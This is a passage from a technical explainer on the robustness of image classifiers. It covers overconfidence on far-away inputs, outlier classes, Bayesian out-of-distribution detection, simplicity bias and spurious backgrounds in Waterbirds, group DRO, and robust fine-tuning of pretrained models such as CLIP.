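The penalty did not harm accuracy. The error on CIFAR-10 test images was 8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with the worst-case version. The penalty lowered confidence on noise, and also on house numbers and adversarial images, which were not in the training set. But it did not change confidence on images of classrooms or the objects in CIFAR-100, which look much more like CIFAR-10 photographs than noise does.

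The theorem still applies because these are still ReLU networks. The median factor by which a noise image had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On MNIST it rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, so the problem has in practice disappeared there.

### An extra class that dominates far away

Another remedy is to change the architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, added an extra class for unusual inputs, with a score that must eventually overtake the others. An ordinary class has a score w·G(x) + b, where G(x) is the list of features from the last hidden layer. The extra class has the score

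w′·G(x)² + b′

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in w′ is positive. Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to t, so the ordinary scores grow like t and the extra one like t².

In the two-class example, let the scores be 0.5t and 0, and give the extra class a score of 0.01t². At t = 10 the scores are 5, 0 and 1, and the first class has a probability of 97.6%. At t = 50 the first class and the extra class have equal scores. At t = 100 the scores are 50, 0 and 100, and the first class's probability is practically zero. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can approach a probability of 1 along any ray, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class has the highest probability in the limit for almost every direction.

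The point at which the extra class takes over depends on the learned weights, and the proof does not determine it. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images and counted how many unusual images it also accepted. On noise multiplied by 10,000, their method accepted none for any of the five training sets, while networks with ordinary training accepted at least 99.4%. *Outlier exposure*, which trains for low confidence on real images instead of noise, accepted more than 99% for four of the five training sets.

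Realistic images are a more useful test, and the squared features made little difference on them. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted 51.1% of unusual images after ordinary training, 11.7% with outlier exposure and 6.0% with the new method. But when a network with an extra class and an ordinary score was trained on the same miscellaneous images, the threshold accepted 5.7%. The improvement on realistic images therefore came from the extra class and its training examples, and the squared features helped only with extreme inputs. A method that models the features with Gaussians was also perfect on the enlarged noise, but it accepted 38.0% of the realistic images.

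### A loss whose constant guess is to abstain

Kang and colleagues suggested using the drift instead of preventing it. If predictions tend towards the optimal constant solution, a designer can choose a loss for which that solution is a cautious action.

In their example, a system earns +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network learns to predict the reward for each action, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, someone who cannot see the image would expect any given class to earn

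0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so the best constant policy is to abstain. On a familiar image, naming a class is worthwhile if its probability p satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p above 80%. As an image becomes more unusual, the predicted rewards drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstains more often. No examples of unusual images are necessary.

Kang and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. The reward-based system abstained more as the shift increased. It received much higher rewards than a standard classifier on shifted images and about the same on ordinary ones. Its rewards were fairly close to those of an ideal system that used the shifted data to set its threshold.

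The standard classifier was a weak baseline, though. It had been trained only to name the right class, which is never "abstain", so it almost never abstained. A fairer comparison would let it abstain whenever its confidence fell below 80%, which requires no retraining. Kang and colleagues do not claim that their method is the best available, and their point about choosing the default answer holds either way. Their method does rely on predictions drifting towards the default, so it offers no protection against adversarial inputs, where predictions move away from it.

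### Why Bayesian uncertainty need not flag outliers

A Bayesian model average loses accuracy on corrupted images, but it seems well suited to recognising unusual inputs, or *outliers*, because the sampled networks should disagree about them. Averaging can also limit confidence along a ray leading away from the training data. If 70% of the sampled networks eventually favour one class and 30% another, the average tends to 70% instead of 100%. But Rashid and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee equal class probabilities far from the data.

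D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayes' theorem alone does not make the functions that fit the data disagree on unusual inputs. Suppose a modeller considers only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule out h, the modeller has no uncertainty about the function, even on inputs unlike the data. Disagreement on unusual inputs requires a prior that includes many functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

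What matters is therefore the *function-space prior*, the distribution over functions that results from the architecture and the prior on the weights together. For an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled Gaussian priors, it is a Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning could then compute the posterior exactly, without the approximations that complicate most studies of Bayesian networks. The variance of the predicted function at a new input x* is

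k(x*, x*) − Σ βᵢ·k(x*, xᵢ)

where k is the kernel, the xᵢ are the training inputs and the βᵢ depend on x* and the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is the reduction due to the data.

With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance returns to the same prior value everywhere away from the data, as it did for the sine wave. This makes the variance suitable for detecting outliers, though less so with many input dimensions, where estimates of data density become unreliable.

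The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms instead gives a prior variance proportional to the squared length of the input. Dimming an image to a tenth of its brightness cuts the prior variance to a hundredth, however strange the image is. The correlation between two inputs depends on the angle between them, not their distance. Every function in this prior satisfies f(t·x) = t·f(x) for t ≥ 0, so if a noise-free measurement gives f(x) = 1, the posterior predicts f(1000·x) = 1000 with no uncertainty. With bias terms this relation is no longer exact, but the kernel still does not measure distance from the data.

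D'Angelo and Henning also tested an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images for each pair. One ordinary test digit had much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. On two-dimensional data, they sampled finite networks with HMC and found the same patterns of uncertainty as in the infinite case. In an earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) caution that their experiments cover only low-dimensional problems. They add that, in practice, Bayesian networks are often only slightly better than other networks at detecting outliers.

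A modeller can choose a different architecture, such as a network with cosine activations. These networks have a kernel close to the squared exponential, and their uncertainty rose with distance from the data in the two-dimensional tests. A modeller can also design a weight prior that imitates a chosen Gaussian process, but existing methods do this only over inputs the modeller specifies in advance. In one example, functions drawn from such a prior resembled the target process inside the specified range but not outside it, where outliers would be.

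Detecting outliers can also conflict with predicting well. D'Angelo and Henning used a squared-exponential kernel and a periodic one to fit data from a repeating curve. The periodic kernel had about half the squared error on test data (0.014 against 0.029, although the margins of error overlapped). But, as with the sine wave, its uncertainty stayed low far outside the data. If the curve does keep repeating, low uncertainty is appropriate there, because the model can still handle those inputs even though they are outliers. A good prior can therefore reduce uncertainty about the answer without making the input more familiar.

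### Detecting classes that were not in the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to ordinary classifiers. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks needs only the features that separate the two. If a photograph of a dog happens to have a truck's values on those features, the network will confidently classify it as a truck. Conversely, the network may have low confidence about a vehicle that could be either, even though the photograph is ordinary.

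In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training classes. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random dog image as more unusual than a random image from the training classes. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily.

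Larger networks had the same problem. Li and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of one set of unusual images. Real detectors don't have such examples in advance, but even with them the classifier could not completely separate the harder sets from ImageNet. A nonlinear classifier might have done somewhat better, so the remaining error is not necessarily the lowest possible.

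Even when the features contain the information needed, a detector has to use the right ones. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unusual images, and the best 32 combinations for one set of these images made detection worse on others.

Li and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods, outlier exposure, extra classes and larger models all leave the basic problem in place. An extra class did reduce the share of accepted images from 51.1% to 5.7% in tests by Rashid and colleagues, but they trained that class on 300,000 other images, which supplied information that the original training set lacked. Noise images supplied much less, which would explain why they left confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs unchanged.

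## Image classifiers that rely on the background

Most of the unusual inputs so far were unlike anything in the training data. Networks also make weird inferences on inputs that are present but rare in the training data. A standard example is the Waterbirds task, in which a network classifies pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the pictures by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto forests, lakes or the ocean. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

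Bird type and background together define four groups. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | about 3,500 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | about 1,070 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the 4,795 training images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Such failures have little effect on average accuracy because the small groups contain so few images. A network that gets 40% of waterbirds on land wrong loses only about half a percentage point of average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues used the usual settings to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned from other photographs. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in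 the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%.

The failure matters once the mix of groups changes, for example if people use the classifier where ducks often walk through woods. This is a covariate shift because a duck in the woods is still a waterbird.

The background rule fails on 240 of the training images, and the trained network classified all of them correctly. But the network could do so by memorising those images while relying on the background for new ones.

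### Evidence that networks favour simple rules

One explanation for why classifiers rely on backgrounds is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest rule that fits the data. Telling forest from water probably takes a simpler rule than telling a gull from a crow.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this bias on functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 outputs describes such a function completely. The function's complexity K(f) is roughly the length of that list after compression. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. The probability of a function f roughly followed the bound

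P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower this limit about a thousandfold.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, but the trained networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple. To check that the bias towards simple functions was responsible, they weakened it by starting tanh networks from larger random weights. The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. Even a modest weakening matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions dominate unless the bias cancels this growth.

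Part of the bias exists before training. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves this for a perceptron (a single-layer network) with random weights. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds a form of the bias in common architectures, independently of gradient descent.

Weight decay can strengthen the bias. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, analysed a simplified network in which every architecture corresponds to a logical formula such as "(A and B) or (not C)". The smallest weights that compute a given function correspond to the shortest formula for it, so penalising large weights also penalises long formulas. The penalty significantly improved generalisation in that model.

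A preference for short formulas helps when the intended rule is simple. The earlier, 2023 version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* says this preference does harm in *shortcut learning*, where a network learns a simple rule that works on the sample data but fails in more general settings.

### When the simplest feature is the fragile one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. Each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. In the first coordinate, positive examples lay between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separated the classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

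To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. They then measured AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the AUC to about 0.5, while shuffling all 49 complex ones left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and adding more complex coordinates, up to 249, made no difference. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed.

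The same thing happened with images. Each picture had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change their scores, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each input has a simple coordinate, x1, which equals the label y (1 or −1), and a complex coordinate, x2, which is 0 for negative examples and randomly 1 or −1 for positive ones. The remaining coordinates are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on x1 are roughly √d times as large as those on x2, where d is the number of coordinates.

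The first step of training suggests why. Because y·x1 is 1 for every example, all the examples that activate a neuron push its x1 weight in the same direction. But y·x2 is equally often 1 and −1, so the pushes on the neuron's x2 weight largely cancel. By the time they might stop cancelling, x1 already separates the classes and little error remains to drive further learning. The x2 weights therefore stay close to their starting values, much like the frozen weights of directions that never vary.

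A network that relies on one coordinate is fragile, because changing that coordinate by about 1 is enough to flip any prediction, even if the other 49 still indicate the correct class. A classifier that used all d coordinates would withstand changes whose total length grows with √d. When Shah and colleagues searched for a single small alteration that would fool a network on many inputs, 99.6% of it fell on the simple coordinate, and 99.3% fell on the digit in the image version. The network's confidence also stays high when every complex feature contradicts the simple one, so a detector that looks for low confidence would miss these errors.

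### A simple rule with memorised exceptions

The networks used the simple coordinate even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made it ambiguous for 10% of examples, so the best threshold on it was right 95% of the time, while the 49 complex coordinates still predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks again did not use the complex coordinates, and they scored about 95% on test data. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a feature that would have classified them all.

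Waterbirds may work in a similar way, with the background as the simple rule and the 240 contradictory images as the exceptions.

Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings on this dataset, including several strengths of weight decay, and none helped. They left out stronger weight decay because it lowered training accuracy to 95% as well. With it, the networks stopped memorising the exceptions but still did not learn the complex coordinates. On a dataset with a perfectly reliable simple coordinate, neither an L2 penalty nor dropout (switching off random units) reduced the networks' reliance on that coordinate.

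Deep ensembles were fairly robust on corrupted images, but they did not help here. When the simple coordinate was noisier, a single network and ensembles of three, five and ten all scored about 75%, because the ensemble members all made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs, made networks somewhat more robust, but they still ignored the complex features. Starting from the weights of a network that had already learned the complex coordinates reduced the bias, which is one reason to expect pretrained features to matter.

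These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because it is hard to define a "feature" in real data. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues link the bias to real backgrounds only by hypothesising that misleading features tend to be simple. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

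### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the average loss in whichever group has the highest one:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g)·Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the loss on one example, and the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. The method is called *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. It then multiplies each gradient step by the weight of the example's group. The network needs no group labels after training.

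However, this objective changes little if the network can fit every training example. A loss cannot be negative, so if the average over all examples is practically zero, the average within each group must be too. A network that has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land therefore minimises both objectives, even if it does badly on new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore made it harder for the network to fit every training example, either by raising the L2 penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1 or by stopping training after one pass through the data. The table shows the results on Waterbirds.

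| Regularisation | Objective | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual L2 penalty | Average loss | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Usual L2 penalty | Worst-group loss | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Average loss | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Worst-group loss | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
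| Early stopping | Worst-group loss | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

With the usual penalty, the worst-group objective raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, although Sagawa and colleagues state that it brought no improvement. Their statement fits their other two tasks better. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. The MultiNLI task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where words like "never" are misleadingly common in contradictions. Worst-group accuracy there was 65.7% with the average loss and 66.4% with the worst-group loss. The gain on Waterbirds may have arisen because the two objectives lead training along different paths, even if both end with almost no training error.

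### Why the penalty needs an objective that names the groups

With the average loss, the strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Regularisation made the weird inference more common.

Under a strong penalty, the network can no longer fit everything, and the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Suppose that only two rules are simple enough to survive the penalty. One uses the background and has a loss of 0.05 on each image in the two large groups and 2 on each image in the two small ones. The other uses the bird and has a loss of 0.2 on every image. The small groups hold 5% of the images, so the average loss of the background rule is

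0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.15

which is lower than 0.2. Ordinary training therefore settles on the background. The highest group loss is 2 for the background rule and 0.2 for the bird rule, so worst-group training settles on the bird.

The training accuracies in the table fit this account. With the strong penalty and the average loss, the network got most of the worst group wrong even in training. After one pass through the data, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% of a classifier that uses only the background. With the strong penalty and the worst-group loss, the network classified 97.5% of the worst group correctly in training. Because the penalty also discouraged memorising, most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

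The L2 penalty favours small weights but does not distinguish birds from backgrounds. The group labels supply that distinction, because a rule based on the background cannot do well in all four groups.

The model still memorised some images in the smallest group, where accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the largest group, so training focuses more on the smallest group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

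A more familiar remedy is to sample all groups equally often during training. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method over a wider range of settings, equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. They also proved that if the loss is convex, some fixed weighting of the data has the same solution as the worst-group objective, and gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, which neural networks have.

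The strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO from 41.1% to 86.7% on CelebA, but on MultiNLI, where the network was the language model BERT, it did no better than the default and sometimes did worse. Early stopping worked on all three tasks.

### When group labels are not available

Group DRO requires someone to suspect in advance that the background is misleading and to label it in every training image. In most applications nobody has done this, and the misleading feature may be one nobody has thought of.

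Sagawa and colleagues reply that many shifts are known beforehand, such as differences between groups of patients or between batches of biological samples. They also tested imperfect labels on CelebA by replacing the label for gender with one for wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty. So the labels can be rough, but lipstick is closely related to gender, and nobody would know to choose a related label for a feature they didn't suspect.

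Later methods need fewer group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts them into those that use group labels in training, those that use them only in a validation set, and those that use none. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also separates methods by the group labels they use, so the need for these labels is still a problem.

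Labelling only a validation set takes much less work, but choosing settings by worst-group accuracy then depends on a few images. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by balancing the backgrounds in their validation set, and they warn that tuning would be noisier with a set drawn from ordinary data. In the validation split used by *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, only 13 of 1,199 images show waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points.

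Methods without group labels usually look for examples that a network fits poorly. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the worst-fitted fraction of the examples. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains one network to rely on easy features, and trains a second with extra weight on the examples that the first gets wrong. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 64.9% for ordinary training, 73.1% for CVaR DRO and 79.1% for LfF. Both methods improve on ordinary training but fall short of the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group labels in a separate experiment.

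The same comparison includes a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in training is on water and every landbird on land. Worst-group accuracy fell to 46.4% for ordinary training, 58.0% for CVaR DRO and 61.5% for LfF. Without exceptions in the training data, the model makes no informative mistakes for CVaR DRO and LfF to use. Group DRO would not help either, because two of its four groups would be empty. As with the sine and the polynomial, two rules fit the training data, one based on the bird and one on the background, and choosing between them requires information from outside that data.

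Another option is to change the data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives images new backgrounds, which breaks the correlation. Instead of the labels, this approach requires knowing that the background is the problem. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares ways to select a small training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and a selection with a better mix of groups gave 63.7%. With the same mix, however, choosing difficult examples gave only 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%. Adding exceptions therefore helps less if they are hard to learn from, which is a risk for methods that search for difficult examples.

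### Learning activation functions that change the bias

The remedies described so far leave the network's preference for simple rules in place. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tried to change that preference through the activation function. Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied on the simple coordinate with each of four standard activation functions, including ReLU and tanh. Teney and colleagues also tried non-standard ones.

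The activation function is defined by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, so it can take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the activation function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the activation function to reduce the trained network's error on validation data. Repeating this with different starting weights and subsets of the data favours activation functions that work in later training runs.

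One measure of a trained network's complexity adds up all the rises and falls in its output along a straight line from one training input to another. The total is low for a function that changes steadily in one direction and high for one that oscillates.

On image classification, learned activation functions brought almost no benefit. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at something very similar to GELU. Elsewhere the gains were larger:

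- When networks had to predict the class of an image as a number instead of choosing a category, learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
- On 16 datasets of tabular data, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some of them simple functions did best.
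- On arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers modulo 27, the learned functions looked like sine waves and networks learned about ten times faster. Across 22 tasks of this general kind, one shared activation function scored 61.5% on average, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

In the arithmetic tasks, the search seems to have found a periodic bias that suits a periodic target, much as a modeller can build one in by hand when fitting a sine wave.

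To study shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues combined MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs into single pictures with ten classes, where both parts predicted the label in training. They then tested each part separately by making the other one random. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for the photographs made the network rely on them more, but its accuracy stayed below that of a ReLU network trained on pictures in which only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the simpler digits.

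Teney and colleagues do not claim to have a method for handling distribution shift. To learn the activation function for photographs, they used validation pictures in which the photograph predicted the label and the digit did not. Someone therefore had to know which feature was misleading, as with methods that use group labels.

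## Fine-tuning pretrained image models without losing robustness

Shah and colleagues found that a network relied less on the simplest feature if it started from weights that already encoded the complex ones. Pretraining on a very large and varied collection of images can supply such weights. A developer then *fine-tunes* the network, which means continuing to train it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The smaller dataset doesn't fully determine what the network learns, and the pretrained model can act as a prior that helps determine the rest. But fine-tuning can also damage what the network learned in pretraining.

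The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images from the web so that the features of each image resemble those of its own caption. CLIP can perform *zero-shot* classification, which requires no further training, by comparing a photograph with one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon".

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tested a large CLIP model on ImageNet and on five collections with some or all of the same classes but a different distribution of images. These collections contain newly gathered photographs, artworks, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an older network had misclassified. Zero-shot accuracy was 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on the other five. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy there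 to 86.2% but lowered the average on the other five to 68.6%.

### A penalty centred on the pretrained weights

The most direct way to use the pretrained model as a prior is an anchoring penalty on the weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, called it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Training minimises

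(loss on the new task) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ0‖²

where θ stands for the current weights and θ0 for the pretrained ones. By the same reasoning as for the ordinary L2 penalty, the result is the MAP solution for a Gaussian prior, now centred on θ0 instead of zero. If the new task needs an output layer that the old network did not have, that layer has no pretrained values, so it gets ordinary weight decay.

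Suppose a single weight has the pretrained value 1, and the loss on the new task is ½·c·(θ − 2)², which is lowest at 2. The number c is the *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The penalised solution is

θ = (c·2 + λ·1) / (c + λ)

With c = 9 and λ = 1 this is 1.9, so the weight moves 90% of the way to the new optimum. With c = 0 the new data have no preference, and the weight stays at 1. (Some papers leave out the ½ in the penalty, which doubles its strength. The weight would then move 9/11, or 82%, of the way.)

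| Penalty | Final weight, curvature 9 | Final weight, curvature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Weight decay (towards 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| L2-SP (towards 1) | 1.9 | 1 |

In fine-tuning, the weights that the training data leaves undecided hold what the network learned in pretraining, and weight decay erases it. Weight decay was useful when those weights were random. Li and colleagues show that the same formula holds along each direction of curvature in a large network, as long as the loss is roughly quadratic.

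They tested the L2-SP penalty on ResNets pretrained on ImageNet or on Places 365, a collection of scenes. After fine-tuning on indoor scenes, accuracy was 84.2% with L2-SP and 79.6% with weight decay. On dog breeds it was 85.1% against 81.4%. When they put the original output layer back, accuracy on the original task had fallen by 14 to 24 points with weight decay, but only 4 to 5 points with L2-SP. The penalty helped preserve old abilities and improved accuracy on the new task, but the tests did not include shifted versions of the new task.

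A statistical argument also supports keeping the weights close to their starting values. If one Gaussian with variance τ² is centred on the trained weights and another on the starting weights, the KL divergence between them is ‖θ − θ0‖²/(2τ²), which contains the same squared distance as the penalty. *PAC-Bayes* theory uses this divergence to bound the gap between training error and test error. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) derive a bound of this type for networks that stay within a distance R of their starting weights. The bound is proportional to R/√M, where M is the number of training examples. Like most such bounds, it applies to test inputs from the training distribution.

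In the table, a weight that the new data do not affect keeps its pretrained value even without a penalty. If real networks behaved only this way, ordinary fine-tuning would do little harm to performance on unusual images.

### How a random output layer distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes some of the harm to how a network's layers interact. Developers usually replace the pretrained network's output layer with one that has random weights. Full fine-tuning then trains this new layer and the layers below it together.

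A model with two inputs and one feature is enough to show the problem. Its output is

v·(b1·x1 + b2·x2)

where the bracket is the feature and v is the output layer. The true rule is y = 2·x1 + 2·x2, and pretraining has found a perfect feature, with b1 = b2 = 1. The right value of v is therefore 2. In every fine-tuning example x2 is 0.

*Linear probing* trains only the output layer. Fitting the data requires v·1 = 2, so v becomes 2, and the model also handles x2 correctly, even though x2 never varied during fine-tuning.

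Full fine-tuning changes b1 too, and any pair with v·b1 = 2 fits the data. Suppose v starts at 0. In each small step, v changes in proportion to b1 and b1 in proportion to v, so v² and b1² grow by equal amounts and v² − b1² stays at its starting value of −1. Together with v·b1 = 2, this gives v ≈ 1.25 and b1 ≈ 1.60. b2 receives no gradient and stays at 1. The final model computes 2·x1 + 1.25·x2, so on the input (1, 3) it returns 5.75 instead of 8.

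Fine-tuning has changed the feature in the direction of the training data but not in the other direction, and the output layer fits only the changed part. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. Early stopping does not help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never gets near 2.

They prove a general version for networks with two linear layers. If the pretrained features are good and the test inputs vary in enough directions that are absent from the training data, the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning stays above a positive lower bound throughout training. The error of linear probing becomes negligible by comparison as the pretrained features approach perfection. Fine-tuning does better on ordinary test data, because it can repair small flaws in the features, which linear probing cannot do.

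### Training the output layer first

The analysis suggests a simple remedy, which is to train the output layer alone and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, v is 2 after the first stage and the error is zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Practitioners already used this two-stage method, but Kumar and colleagues were the first to study it as a way to improve robustness. They compared it with the alternatives on ten distribution shifts:

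| Method | Average accuracy, in-distribution | Average accuracy, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was widest for a network trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. Full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy on these, linear probing 79.7% and the two-stage method 80.7%. On CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of the CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by 92.3% to 82.7%. This fits the theory, which predicts that full fine-tuning does harm only when the shift is large.

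Kumar and colleagues also checked the mechanism. They chose each method's settings, including when to stop fine-tuning, by accuracy on the shifted data, which a developer would not normally have. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of individual images in an animal task, where the network might train on black bears and be tested on polar bears. On average, the features moved by 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for shifted images.

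The difference has the predicted sign, but it is much smaller than in the two-input example, where the untrained direction does not move at all. The two-stage method supports the theory better. It moved the features of ordinary images by only 0.0011, so most of the movement seems to come from starting with a random output layer.

An L2-SP penalty should also prevent distortion. In the example, if the penalty is on the distance of b1 from 1, the total loss is lowest at b1 = 1 and v = 2, where both the error and the penalty are zero. On the animal task, the penalty raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 77.7% to 80.0%, about half the improvement from the two-stage method, which reached 82.6%. Kumar and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by in-distribution accuracy, which may have favoured a weak penalty.

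The two-stage method does not always recover all the accuracy lost in ordinary fine-tuning. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) lists results for a medium-sized CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracy on the collection of artworks was 77.6% zero-shot, 64.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.9% with the two-stage method.

### Averaging the old and new weights

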